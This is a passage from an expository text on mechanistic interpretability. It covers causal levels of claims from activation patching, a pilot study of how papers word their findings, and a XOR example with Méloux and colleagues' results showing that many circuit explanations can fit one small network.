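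Joshi and colleagues place activation patching and causal tracing on the second level. For example, if swapping the output of head 9.6 changes GPT-2's answers on indirect object identification (IOI), the head affects those answers under the tested conditions. This does not show that the result will hold for every similar prompt, or that this head is "the" mechanism for the task, because other heads might have the same effect.

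To extend a result to new prompts, a researcher needs to know which differences from the old prompts could alter the effect. Researchers in causal inference call this the problem of transportability. In patching, the list of important IOI heads changes with the names a researcher corrupts, and average traces of factual recall can hide prompts on which the model is guessing. Averages can also hide differences between facts. In GPT-J, the average effect is largest in early-to-middle layers, but Hase and colleagues found many facts whose effects peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Testing new templates, subjects and contrasts makes a general claim more plausible, although no finite set of prompts can guarantee it.

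The argument about the third level is more open to dispute. Joshi and colleagues ask what a model that answered "Paris" would have answered if its layer-5 activation had come from the Colosseum prompt. They argue that patching alone cannot settle this, because a counterfactual also requires a causal model that specifies what to hold fixed. However, a network's weights and prompt determine its computation, so a researcher can rerun the network with only that activation replaced and observe the answer.

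A counterfactual about a concept is harder to evaluate than one about an activation. For example, "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has no definite answer until researchers specify which change to the activations counts as recognising harm. Even when they can rerun the model directly, they must specify what to hold fixed, because a component's effect depends on which later components may respond, as path patching shows.

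Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how interpretability papers word their findings. A language model labelled 186 claims from 50 papers, and other language models repeated the labelling. The wording of 53.5% of the 185 scored claims could imply a higher level than the method reached. The share fell to 47.0% when the researchers allowed conventional verbs and phrases such as "the circuit".

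Under the labelling rules, "encodes" counts as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can recover the information. The language models also agreed only moderately on the level of the claims (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study therefore shows how easily a reader could infer too much from the wording, but it doesn't show that half of the claims are false.

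### Several explanations for one network

A further problem arises even when a researcher can test every possible input. The algorithms that fit the hierarchical-equality network perfectly were compatible with one another, but rival explanations can also pass all the tests. Take a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With A and B each equal to 0 or 1, suppose that its hidden neurons are

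h₁ = A + B

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(A − B)

h₄ = ReLU(B − A)

where ReLU again sets negative values to zero. The network answers True if h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is greater than 0.5.

| Inputs | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Whole sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of neurons gives the right answer without the other. The first pair computes "A or B, but not both", while the second checks for "A without B" and "B without A". A researcher who kept either pair alone would find a circuit with perfect accuracy and a clear algorithm.

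Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network learned XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested it in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the neurons that feed it.
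- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

The first method yielded 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second yielded 159 perfect matches, which included both algorithms. Unlike Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores, these did not depend on transforming the activations with arbitrarily complicated functions.

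The number of valid explanations grew rapidly when the researchers trained more networks on single logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Among networks with at least one, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts for the larger networks are underestimates because the search covered only the sparser circuits.

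Not every item in these totals is a distinct explanation of the network. The circuit test does not require a circuit to be minimal, so some circuits may differ only by an unnecessary connection. The tests are also unusually easy to pass, because a single logic gate has only four possible inputs and two possible outputs. When the researchers trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one gate and four, but did not change significantly beyond four. Richer tasks may therefore rule out more explanations, though more than one remained in these experiments.

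Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the computation of its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the full network has at least that many. These results don't show how ambiguous explanations of large language models are, but the researchers argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at larger scale should explain why.

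Preferring the simplest, sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour. For those who do want a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria that also account for the parts left out. Under such criteria, a researcher who had kept only h₁ and h₂ in the four-neuron example would have to explain what h₃ and h₄ do, and would discover that the network computes the same answer twice.
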